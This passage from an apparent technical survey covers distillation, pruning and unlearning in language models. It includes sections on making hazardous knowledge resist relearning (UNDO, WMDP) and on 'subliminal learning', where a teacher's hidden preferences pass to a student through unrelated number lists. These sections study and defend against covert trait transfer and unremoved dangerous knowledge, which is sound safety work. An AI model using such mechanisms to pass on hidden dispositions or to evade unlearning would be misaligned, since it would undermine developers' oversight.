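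Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat", and only three words could come last. The teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.90, "sofa" 0.09 and "moon" 0.01. The student also gives "mat" 0.90 but swaps the other two. Both models have the same loss on the text, −ln 0.90 or 0.105, so that loss does not favour either ranking of "sofa" and "moon". The divergence between their predictions at temperature 1 is 0.09 × ln 9 + 0.01 × ln(1/9), or 0.18, and reducing it teaches the student that "sofa" is more likely than "moon". At temperature 2 the teacher's probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the divergence term, including the factor of 4, rises to 0.65. A higher temperature therefore puts more weight on what the teacher has learned about unlikely words.

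### Pruning first, then distilling

Nvidia's Minitron method combines pruning and distillation. Engineers train only the largest model in a family, prune it, and use the remaining weights as the student's starting point. The unpruned model is the teacher. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes using this method to shrink Nemotron-4 from 15 billion weights to 8 billion and 4 billion. The 8-billion-weight model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier Nvidia model of the same size. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, Minitron can shrink a model by a factor of two to four using less than 3% of the original pretraining data.

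In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Nvidia's researchers cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion weights in two ways, by removing layers and by narrowing them. The narrower version kept more accuracy. The version with fewer layers is the Nvidia model that did badly on Shrestha and colleagues' arithmetic test. It was distilled on 94 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the roughly 16 trillion that Kumar and colleagues' estimate implies for Llama 3 8B.

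The quick recovery suggests that the remaining weights still hold much of what the model learned. But the teacher's probabilities carry more information per token than plain text, and the 40-fold saving is relative to an older model with a different training recipe. The final scores also don't separate facts that survived pruning from facts that the student relearned from the teacher.

### Small students at mathematics and at facts

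Google distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3 from larger teachers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives scores for facts and reasoning at each size. SimpleQA asks short, difficult factual questions with no supporting text. MATH and HiddenMath contain competition-style problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's answer is supported by a document in the prompt. The percentages in the table are shares of the largest model's score.

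| | 1 billion weights | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.2 (22%) | 4.0 (40%) | 6.3 (63%) | 10.0 |
| MATH | 48.0 (54%) | 75.6 (85%) | 83.8 (94%) | 89.0 |
| HiddenMath | 15.8 (26%) | 43.0 (71%) | 54.5 (90%) | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.9 (6%) | 12.6 (42%) | 24.6 (83%) | 29.7 |
| FACTS Grounding | 36.4 (49%) | 70.1 (94%) | 75.8 (101%) | 74.9 |

The 4-billion-weight model keeps most of the largest model's mathematical ability and nearly all of its ability to work from a document, but only 40% of its factual recall. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that pruned models lose stored facts before they lose the ability to use facts in the prompt. Programming ability fits less well, since it falls about as much as recall.

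The comparison also depends on whether scores are expressed as percentages or odds. Percentages are hard to compare here because SimpleQA scores are close to zero and the better MATH scores are close to 100. Going from 4 to 27 billion weights multiplies the odds (questions answered correctly for each one failed) by 2.6 on MATH and 2.7 on SimpleQA, so the difference nearly disappears. The smaller models were also trained on fewer tokens, from 2 trillion for the smallest to 14 trillion for the largest.

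The 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 beats the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 on MATH (75.6 to 55.6) and HiddenMath (43.0 to 14.8), but loses on SimpleQA (4.0 to 9.2). Changing the scale of the scores cannot reverse these rankings. Better training, including distillation and reinforcement learning, fitted more mathematical skill into a model about one-seventh the size, but did not do the same for facts.

The trend continued with the next generation. The smallest model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 2.3 billion weights, or 5 billion counting its lookup tables for tokens. It scores higher than the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest (37.5 to 20.8) and on programming (44.0 to 29.1), but lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam (60.0 to 67.6). Gemma 4 models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a small model more computation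 per question without more weights. This helps much less when a question depends on an isolated fact that the weights do not contain.

Wider surveys, which include models that were not distilled, also link factual knowledge to model size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights across 16 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Size explained about 79% of the variation. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores did.

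Developers have distilled reasoning into very small models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the models that DeepSeek trained with its R1 model as the teacher. R1 has 671 billion weights, and the students have 1.5 to 70 billion. These students were existing Qwen and Llama models, so they already had factual knowledge from their own pretraining. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-stage method for students with as few as 0.6 billion weights. The students first learn from answers that the teachers wrote. Then they write their own answers, and training brings their probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports that small distilled reasoners performed comparably to models more than ten times larger when they were given relevant documents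 to supply missing facts.

Skill transfer also has limits. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion weights or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning examples or from larger teachers. They learned more from shorter, simpler solutions.

### When the loss holds back facts

A student model can recall facts poorly for reasons other than limited capacity. He et al. took a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. They compared ordinary training with distillation from a 7-billion-weight teacher, in which the text and the teacher counted equally. Distillation raised the student's GSM8K score from 40.4% to 57.8% but lowered its closed-book TriviaQA score from 56.7% to 53.9%. Both versions had the same number of weights and saw the same text, so capacity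 can't explain the difference.

They trace it to the teacher's confidence. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about and only 5% of those it was least certain about, so most of the facts left to learn were ones the teacher was unsure of. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.1, then at temperature 1 ordinary training pushes the right answer up with a force of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the teacher's term pushes with only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An equal mix of the two gives 0.55, or 61% of the ordinary force. For the facts the teacher was least certain about, He and colleagues measured about half the ordinary force.

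They addressed this by using the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it was most confident, and the plain text for the rest. The student's average reasoning score rose from 26.1% to 44.7%, while its factual recall fell only from 30.3% to 29.3%. The recall gap closed after the usual later stages of training. In a student that started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both abilities. Overall, the evidence still suggests that mathematical skill compresses further than isolated facts, but the size of the difference in any one model family depends partly on how its developers trained it.

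### Why a fresh student forgets better

Distillation can also test whether a model has really lost an ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean. They wanted to remove the Korean (the forget set) and keep the English (the retain set). As an ideal comparison, they trained another model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. In a parallel experiment, they tried to make a model lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

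They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the divergence was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the model had completely forgotten Korean. Yet when they trained it on Korean again for up to 500 steps, it recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

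The loss explains the difference because it compares only outputs, and many settings of the weights give the same outputs. A model that knows Korean can match the oracle's outputs by suppressing the language while keeping most of the underlying knowledge. Once the outputs match, the loss is zero, and further training on it does not remove the remaining knowledge. The fresh student never had that knowledge, and the oracle's outputs did not supply it.

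Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge have no oracle, because making one means filtering all the pretraining data and training again from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the suppressed model into a new model of the same size. The student resisted relearning much better than the suppressed model, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The results depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, one unlearning method produced a teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a teacher that scored 80% and 1.3%.

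Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It changes every weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

Here α sets the amount of damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (none of the old weight remains), and is unrelated to the α in the distillation loss. β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.40 and a noise value of −0.20 give a new weight of 0.16 − 0.012, or 0.148. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and UNDO can work without noise. The undamaged suppressed model then teaches the damaged copy until the copy regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the material to be kept or completes one pass through the pretraining data.

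More damage slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, the benefit was noticeable at α = 0.2 and grew roughly in line with compute. For arithmetic, a benefit required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

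The results were weaker on WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Applied to Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and lost ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining. The task may also be harder because dangerous biology shares much of its content with ordinary biology, whereas Korean, which made up half of the small model's training data, is easy to tell from English.

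Because UNDO damages the whole network, it can be used without knowing where the unwanted knowledge is stored, and its success doesn't show where that is.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a newly initialized student learns the behavior in its teacher's outputs but little of what those outputs leave out. Work on subliminal learning seems to conflict with this, since Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

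*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy of the original model, without the instruction, then trains on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before training.

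Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A model with two weights shows why. Both copies start with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The strength of the cat preference is w₁, and the output on number lists is w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher raises w₁ to 1.1, which also raises the teacher's output from 2.0 to 2.1. To match 2.1, the student's training raises both weights equally, to 1.05. The student gains half the teacher's added preference for cats, although it trained only on numbers. In a student with a different starting point, the preference might instead depend on w₁ − w₂, and the same update would leave it unchanged.

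*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the condition in general terms. Write d for the change that turned the original model into the teacher, and u for the student's update. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

|u|² − 2(u · d)

If the student's update points even partly toward the teacher's weights, a small enough update brings the student closer to the teacher. The effect suggests entanglement because it requires the number task and the animal preference to share some weights.

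Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether these connections are meaningful, as they would be if the teacher wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened any transfer that relied on meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, so accidental connections seem to play a large part.

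Shared starting weights help, but they are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from the students in known ways. For Pythia models with 160 million weights, they counted the students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
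|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance. In OLMo, another model family, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing. Some of the signal is also simpler than the theory suggests. Tang and colleagues built number lists that kept only how often the teacher used each number, with no pattern from one number to the next. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

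The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students through small adapters, using the model's default opening instructions. In the strongest case, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same instructions but in 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, so they consider it a by-product of adapters. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

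### Whether the two findings conflict

A cat-loving teacher has an active preference that slightly alters its other outputs, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments, unlearning had suppressed the teacher's Korean, so its outputs gave the student little Korean to learn from. Their fresh students also started with different weights from the teacher's, which weakens subliminal transfer in most tests. Hadley and Gultepe's noise result doesn't count against UNDO, because they gave teacher and student identical noise, while UNDO damages only the student.

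The amount of information matters too. Choosing one favourite out of 50 animals takes at most 5.6 bits, about an eighth of the information in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. A faint signal in number frequencies might carry that much but be far too weak to carry a language or a body of technical knowledge.

The findings are therefore compatible, but they limit how far a developer can rely on distillation as a filter. At α = 0.25 without noise, UNDO shrinks every weight by a quarter and leaves their proportions unchanged, so the student still shares much of the teacher's structure. Tang and colleagues' results also show that a new starting point does not reliably prevent a student from inheriting a simple preference. Distilling an unlearned model may keep a large body of knowledge from reaching the student and still pass on an unwanted disposition, which the developer would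 have to test for separately.

### Size without location

A successful student puts an upper limit on how large a network must be to produce a behaviour. The 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 scores 75.6% on MATH, so 4 billion weights are enough for that score. This doesn't mean that a larger model keeps its mathematics in 4 billion of its own weights, because the distillation loss depends only on the teacher's outputs. The same student could learn equally well from model A, B or C in the eight-neuron example.

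The results of He and colleagues show that a student's failure to match its teacher doesn't set a lower limit on the network size needed either, because the same network might have learned more with a different loss.

Removing layers from a student model can help show where it stores what it learned. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and from the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. In both models, removing certain early or middle layers sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K. The distilled version lost slightly less accuracy when deeper layers were removed.

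Subliminal learning is one partial exception. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) created the teacher's bias by adding a fixed vector to its activations at chosen layers, and part of that vector reappeared in the student at the same layers. Hadley and Gultepe also found a sharp peak at the layer where they added the vector. In both cases the experimenters chose the location, and the student began as a copy of the teacher's original model. When Hadley and Gultepe instead gave the teacher its preference through written instructions, the student acquired the preference but showed no peak at any layer.

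## Selective pruning experiments: whether one ability can be cut out

Selective pruning directly tests where in a model an ability is located, which distillation cannot do. Experimenters rank a trained model's components by their effect on one ability, delete some of them, and measure that ability and others. If the ability has its own separate set of components, deleting them should remove it without impairing other abilities, and deleting all the other components should leave it intact.

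### Scores for one ability

Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one ability and delete the rest, starting with the components that mattered least to it. For a component g, such as a neuron with all the weights that lead into and out of it, their ablation score is

s_g = | average loss without g − average loss with g |

The average covers only examples of the wanted ability. Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons, so for language models they estimate the score from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes:

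estimated s_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θ_i) × (−θ_i) |, summed over the weights θ_i in g

Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, with gradients of −0.04 and 0.10. Setting both weights to zero changes them by −0.5 and +0.2. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.04. One gradient calculation is enough to estimate this for every component.

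The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way to zero, which is less safe for important components. On a batch of Python code, the logarithms of the estimated and measured scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream (single positions in its list of numbers), where the estimate was almost useless.

Even an exact score measures only how important a neuron is to the wanted ability. A neuron with a high score stays in the model, even though it may also support unwanted abilities.

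### Two families of parity puzzles

The puzzles about strings of 0s and 1s mentioned earlier were designed to test this. Each string has six control bits followed by 18 task bits, three for each control bit. When one control bit is on, the network has to tell whether that bit's three task bits contain an odd number of 1s. When three control bits are on, it has to do the same for all nine of their task bits together. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of puzzles, each made up of three simple puzzles and the nine-bit puzzle that combines them.

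They then tried to keep the first family's nine-bit puzzle and remove the second's. They scored every hidden neuron on 2,000 examples of the puzzle they wanted to keep, then deleted neurons starting with the lowest scores. Accuracy fell quickly, so they trained the pruned network for 1,000 more steps. That is too few to learn a nine-bit puzzle from scratch, so any skill that returned must have relied on what was left in the network.

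They pruned until the wanted skill could only just recover to 98% accuracy, then checked whether the unwanted skill could recover too. Across five network widths and five random seeds, the results ranged from the heavy entanglement described earlier to clean removal of the unwanted skill. Some neurons had high scores on most of the puzzles, including puzzles from different families.

A change in training made removal reliable. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on the wanted puzzle alone, and added a penalty called the group lasso to the loss:

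penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g), summed over all neurons

This penalty pushes a neuron's weights towards zero with the same force however small they are. A neuron with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 is pushed in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8, and so is one with weights of 0.03 and 0.04. The weights of neurons that aren't needed for the wanted puzzle therefore shrink to zero, while the loss preserves the others. Afterwards the networks tolerated much heavier pruning, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of sparsity.

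The extra training rearranged the network, concentrating the wanted skill in fewer neurons and weakening everything else, so this success is not evidence that the two skills were separate to begin with. The training also used only examples of the wanted skill. To remove one ability from a general-purpose model, a developer would need training data that covers everything worth keeping.

The same study suggests why some skills can't be separated even in principle. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a 16-bit puzzle alone, and none learned it. When the training data also included the four simple puzzles that make it up, 27 of 40 learned it. The networks probably solve the simple puzzles in the first layer and combine the answers in the second. If so, deleting a simple skill would break the complex one built on it, even if each had its own neurons.

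### Python in a general-purpose model

In the Python experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, deleting low-scoring components initially did less harm than deleting random ones, but retraining eliminated the difference. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

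Poor scores may be part of the reason. With a correlation of only 0.05, the "targeted" choice of residual dimensions may have been barely better than a random one. Michaud and colleagues also say a more sophisticated pruning method might do better.

The pruned models did inherit something useful, since they reached a given loss on Python with much less data than models trained from scratch or distilled from Llama 3.1 8B. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they did not fully tune each method. Random pruning worked about as well, so useful knowledge must have survived in whichever half of the neurons remained. This fits with knowledge being stored redundantly, or spread so widely that any large sample of neurons contains a usable part of it.

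Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python. The experiment shows that Python ability can survive in a smaller network, but not whether the model lost its other abilities. A developer would need to know that before calling the model narrow.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, define a specialist by its language, subject and task, such as summarising Korean legal documents, and delete only the neurons that have little effect on any of the three. With 25% of its weights removed and no retraining, Llama 3 8B kept 92% of its score on the Korean summaries, 83% on English medical questions and 94% on judging the sentiment of Chinese shopping reviews.

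In Zhao and colleagues' wider tests, the specialists made from Llama 3 8B kept 83% to 92% of their specialist scores, depending on the setting, and about 80% of their scores on general English tests. The small difference suggests that the pruning was not very selective, perhaps because of the rule for choosing neurons. To count as irrelevant to Korean, for example, a neuron had to be unimportant for all of the Korean documents they used, which covered many subjects. A neuron that passes this test for the language, the subject and the task is probably one the model seldom needs for anything.

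### Removing the ability to write code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, had earlier tried to remove one ability and keep the rest. Their score compares two sets of text:

score = importance on forget text / (importance on retain text + ε)

For MLP neurons, importance is the average size of the activation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.8 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 4, while one that averages 2.0 on code and 2.5 on other text scores 0.8. The first neuron is deleted, although the second is more active on code, because deleting the second would also damage performance on other text. Each round of pruning removed 2% of the neurons, and the scores were then recalculated because other parts of a model can take over from a deleted one.

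Coding ability was partly separable from the model's other abilities. In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion weights, deleting selected neurons reduced accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When code accuracy was reduced by 80%, general accuracy fell by about 20%. The damage grew gradually as more neurons were deleted, and there was no point at which coding ability was gone and other abilities were intact.

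The more similar two abilities are, the harder they are to separate. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, presumably because programming languages have so much in common. Dangerous knowledge is often closely related to harmless knowledge, as Lee and colleagues found with hazardous and ordinary biology.

How selective the pruning was also depended on which component was pruned. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the largest gap they could get between the damage to code and the damage to general text. In OPT-1.3B, it was 59.6 points when they pruned MLP neurons and 28.4 when they pruned single dimensions inside the attention heads. Pruning whole attention heads was even less selective. In Pythia-1.4B, the two smaller units gave almost the same gap, 46.2 and 46.6 points.

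Of the language models Pochinkov and Schoots studied, only Pythia was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of neurons at each training step. Abilities were easier to separate in the models trained with dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would make a model store things redundantly. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether dropout caused this.

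They also suggest that pruning is more likely to remove an ability entirely than methods that only train a model to behave differently. They did not retrain the pruned models on code to check this, because they thought it would take too many resources. In the parity networks, skills that seemed to be gone often came back after a little training, so the low scores on code may overstate how much knowledge the pruning destroyed.

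### Memorised passages

Models also memorise some passages of text, and a single passage is a much narrower target for pruning than the ability to program. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that, in image classifiers, a memorised example often depends on a small set of neurons, but these may be scattered over many layers. When they are, searching for a single layer that stores the example would fail, even though few neurons are involved.

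Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) compared several ways of finding the neurons responsible for memorised text in language models in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* One of their two tests used information they had planted in known weights. In the other, they deleted the neurons each method picked out for a passage and checked whether the model could still recite it. According to a summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods found neurons that contribute to memorisation, but deleting them often damaged the model's memory of other passages too. The neurons were necessary for the passage but not specific to it, which is a mild form of the arrangement in model C.

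Pruning that isn't aimed at recitation can also reduce it. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) deleted the smallest weights in Pythia models and tested the models on 5,000 passages from their training data. In the model with 2.8 billion weights, removing 20–30% of the weights lowered the share of passages recited exactly from 1.5% to 0.48%, while perplexity rose only from 9.32 to 10.04.

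However, exact recitation is fragile for the same reason that long mathematical solutions are. A model that predicts each token of a 48-token passage correctly with probability 0.95 recites the whole passage only 9% of the time, although it still predicts nearly every token correctly.

The measurements are also noisy. The unpruned 410-million-weight model recited about 1.5% of the passages in one set of tests and 0.5% in another. Pruning only the attention layers reduced recitation most, and Gupta and colleagues infer that these layers store much of what the model memorises. But this pruning also raised perplexity the most, so the attention layers may just be easier to damage.

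### Directions in the weights

All these experiments delete components that the architecture defines. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead delete directions in the weights. They choose the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly along a direction.

They ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. At each MLP weight matrix W, they recorded the input a and the gradient g of the loss at the output, and averaged their products with themselves:

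A = average of a aᵀ, and G = average of g gᵀ

The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular input directions v_j, and each eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared size of the input along that direction. The eigenvectors u_i of G are output directions, and each eigenvalue λ_i measures how strongly the loss depends on the output along that direction. Any weight matrix is a sum of components that each connect one input direction to one output direction:

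W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The estimated curvature of a component is λ_i × μ_j. Merullo and colleagues rank the components by this product, keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 60% of the total, and set the remaining C_ij to zero. Suppose two output directions have eigenvalues of 4 and 1, and two input directions have eigenvalues of 9 and 1. The four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which total 50. The first component alone accounts for 72%, so the other three are set to zero.

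Directions used for memorisation have low curvature here because the curvature is averaged over many texts. Earlier work had found that the loss around a memorised example is unusually sharp, but a direction that is sharp for only one passage has a low average. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, while another has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.01, so the direction that many texts share ranks well above the one that serves a single passage.

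Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
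| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source text in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The order matches the one that Jin and colleagues found in pruned models, although the unit removed is quite different. Arithmetic suffered most among the ordinary abilities. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original up to the final sum, then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Long answers can't be the only cause of the drop in arithmetic, because the model also writes out its reasoning for true-or-false expressions, and its accuracy on those improved.

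Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the heads of companies, the rarest type of fact tested, but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. Any method that ranks parts of a model by average importance is likely to have this effect, as in the earlier example of the toxin and Wanda's scores.

The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. Curvature also only partly separates memorised text from other text. In layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded just 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. Some recitation returned when Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, and the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could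 bring them back.

The cause of the arithmetic loss is uncertain. The model may have memorised sums in the same way as quotations, or it may have precise machinery for arithmetic that it uses for few other texts. In either case, the weights involved would have low average curvature.

### Why directions can separate what neurons mix

A two-neuron example shows why the choice of unit matters. Suppose ability A uses the pattern (1, 1), with both neurons active, and ability B uses (1, −1). Deleting the first neuron leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both abilities lose half their signal and interfere with each other. Deleting the direction (1, −1) instead removes B and leaves A unchanged. An experimenter who deletes only neurons would conclude that the two abilities are inseparable.

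Merullo and colleagues' components are even more precise, because each one joins an input direction to an output direction. This lets the researchers delete an input pattern's connection to one output and keep its other connections.

Superposition limits how selective pruning can be. With three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, removing the direction of one shortens the other two by 13% each. In a layer with many overlapping features, removing a whole subject would mean removing many such directions.

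The comparison with other methods gives qualified support for removing directions rather than individual weights. An earlier method, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations, which were not among the examples. The curvature edit, which removes directions, reduced recitation of both. However, BalancedSubnet preserved 90% of the GSM8K score and 98% of the TriviaQA score, far more than the curvature edit did.

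The curvature ranking may not be essential either. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into directions without using any text. It reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, at almost the same perplexity. In the language model, most of the benefit seems to come from deleting directions, whether or not curvature is used to choose them.

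Curvature also sorts directions by how widely the model uses them, not by subject. Pruning by curvature would probably remove a dangerous fact early if it appeared rarely in the training data, along with harmless rare facts and some arithmetic. Well-known dangerous knowledge might survive.

### Whether experts divide by subject

Mixture-of-experts models seem to offer ready-made units for removal, because their MLP weights are already divided into experts. If one expert held the model's knowledge of chemistry and another held its knowledge of programming, a developer could delete the chemistry expert.

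Coding experiments appear to support this picture. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) scored the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on text that was 70% coding and 30% general. Each expert's score was the average size of its output, multiplied by the weight the model gives it. When the lower-scoring 128 of the 256 experts in each layer were deleted, the share of problems the model solved rose from 89.0% to 89.6% on HumanEval+, a test of writing Python, and fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on MBPP+, another coding test. Its perplexity on general chat rose from 5.20 to 12.00.

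Deleting random experts made the model collapse, so the choice of experts matters much more here than the choice of neurons did in Michaud and colleagues' experiments after retraining. Jha also ranked experts by the ratio of their importance on coding to their importance on general text, much as Pochinkov and Schoots had done with neurons. Keeping the experts with the highest ratios did not work, and the more weight this ratio had in the selection, the worse the model became. Writing code evidently depends on experts that the model uses for everything. The rise in chat perplexity may not measure the loss of general ability well, since another of Jha's pruned models had better perplexity than the original but scored 58 points lower at writing working code.

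A few experts seem indispensable whatever the subject. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found the same experts using English and Chinese text, mathematics and code, and deleting them left the models repeating themselves and unable to reason. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) removed about half the experts and still matched the original's performance, with a similar pattern in every subject. It used general text to choose which experts to keep, which favours those that serve all subjects, so it may have missed specialists.

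Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. For each of several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code, they found the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance. Neurons therefore specialise by domain, though many serve more than one.

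The specialised neurons are unevenly distributed across experts. For a given domain, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to that domain, and the models sent more of the domain's tokens to these experts. But the same experts contained neurons for other domains, so deleting a whole expert removes those too.

Zhou and colleagues also compared text from the same domain in two formats, multiple-choice questions and written answers. The most important neurons for the two formats overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Some of the neurons found with a multiple-choice medical exam may therefore matter more for answering multiple-choice questions than for medical knowledge. Deleting them could lower the exam score but leave much of the model's ability to write about medicine intact.

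### The unit removed and the training that follows

Pruning smaller units does not always preserve more of a model's performance. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from GLM-4.7-Flash, its average score fell from 74.7 to 71.9, compared with 69.0 when they removed a quarter of its experts. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing half the experts lowered the score from 78.5 to 60.8, while removing half the neurons lowered it to 52.7 at best.

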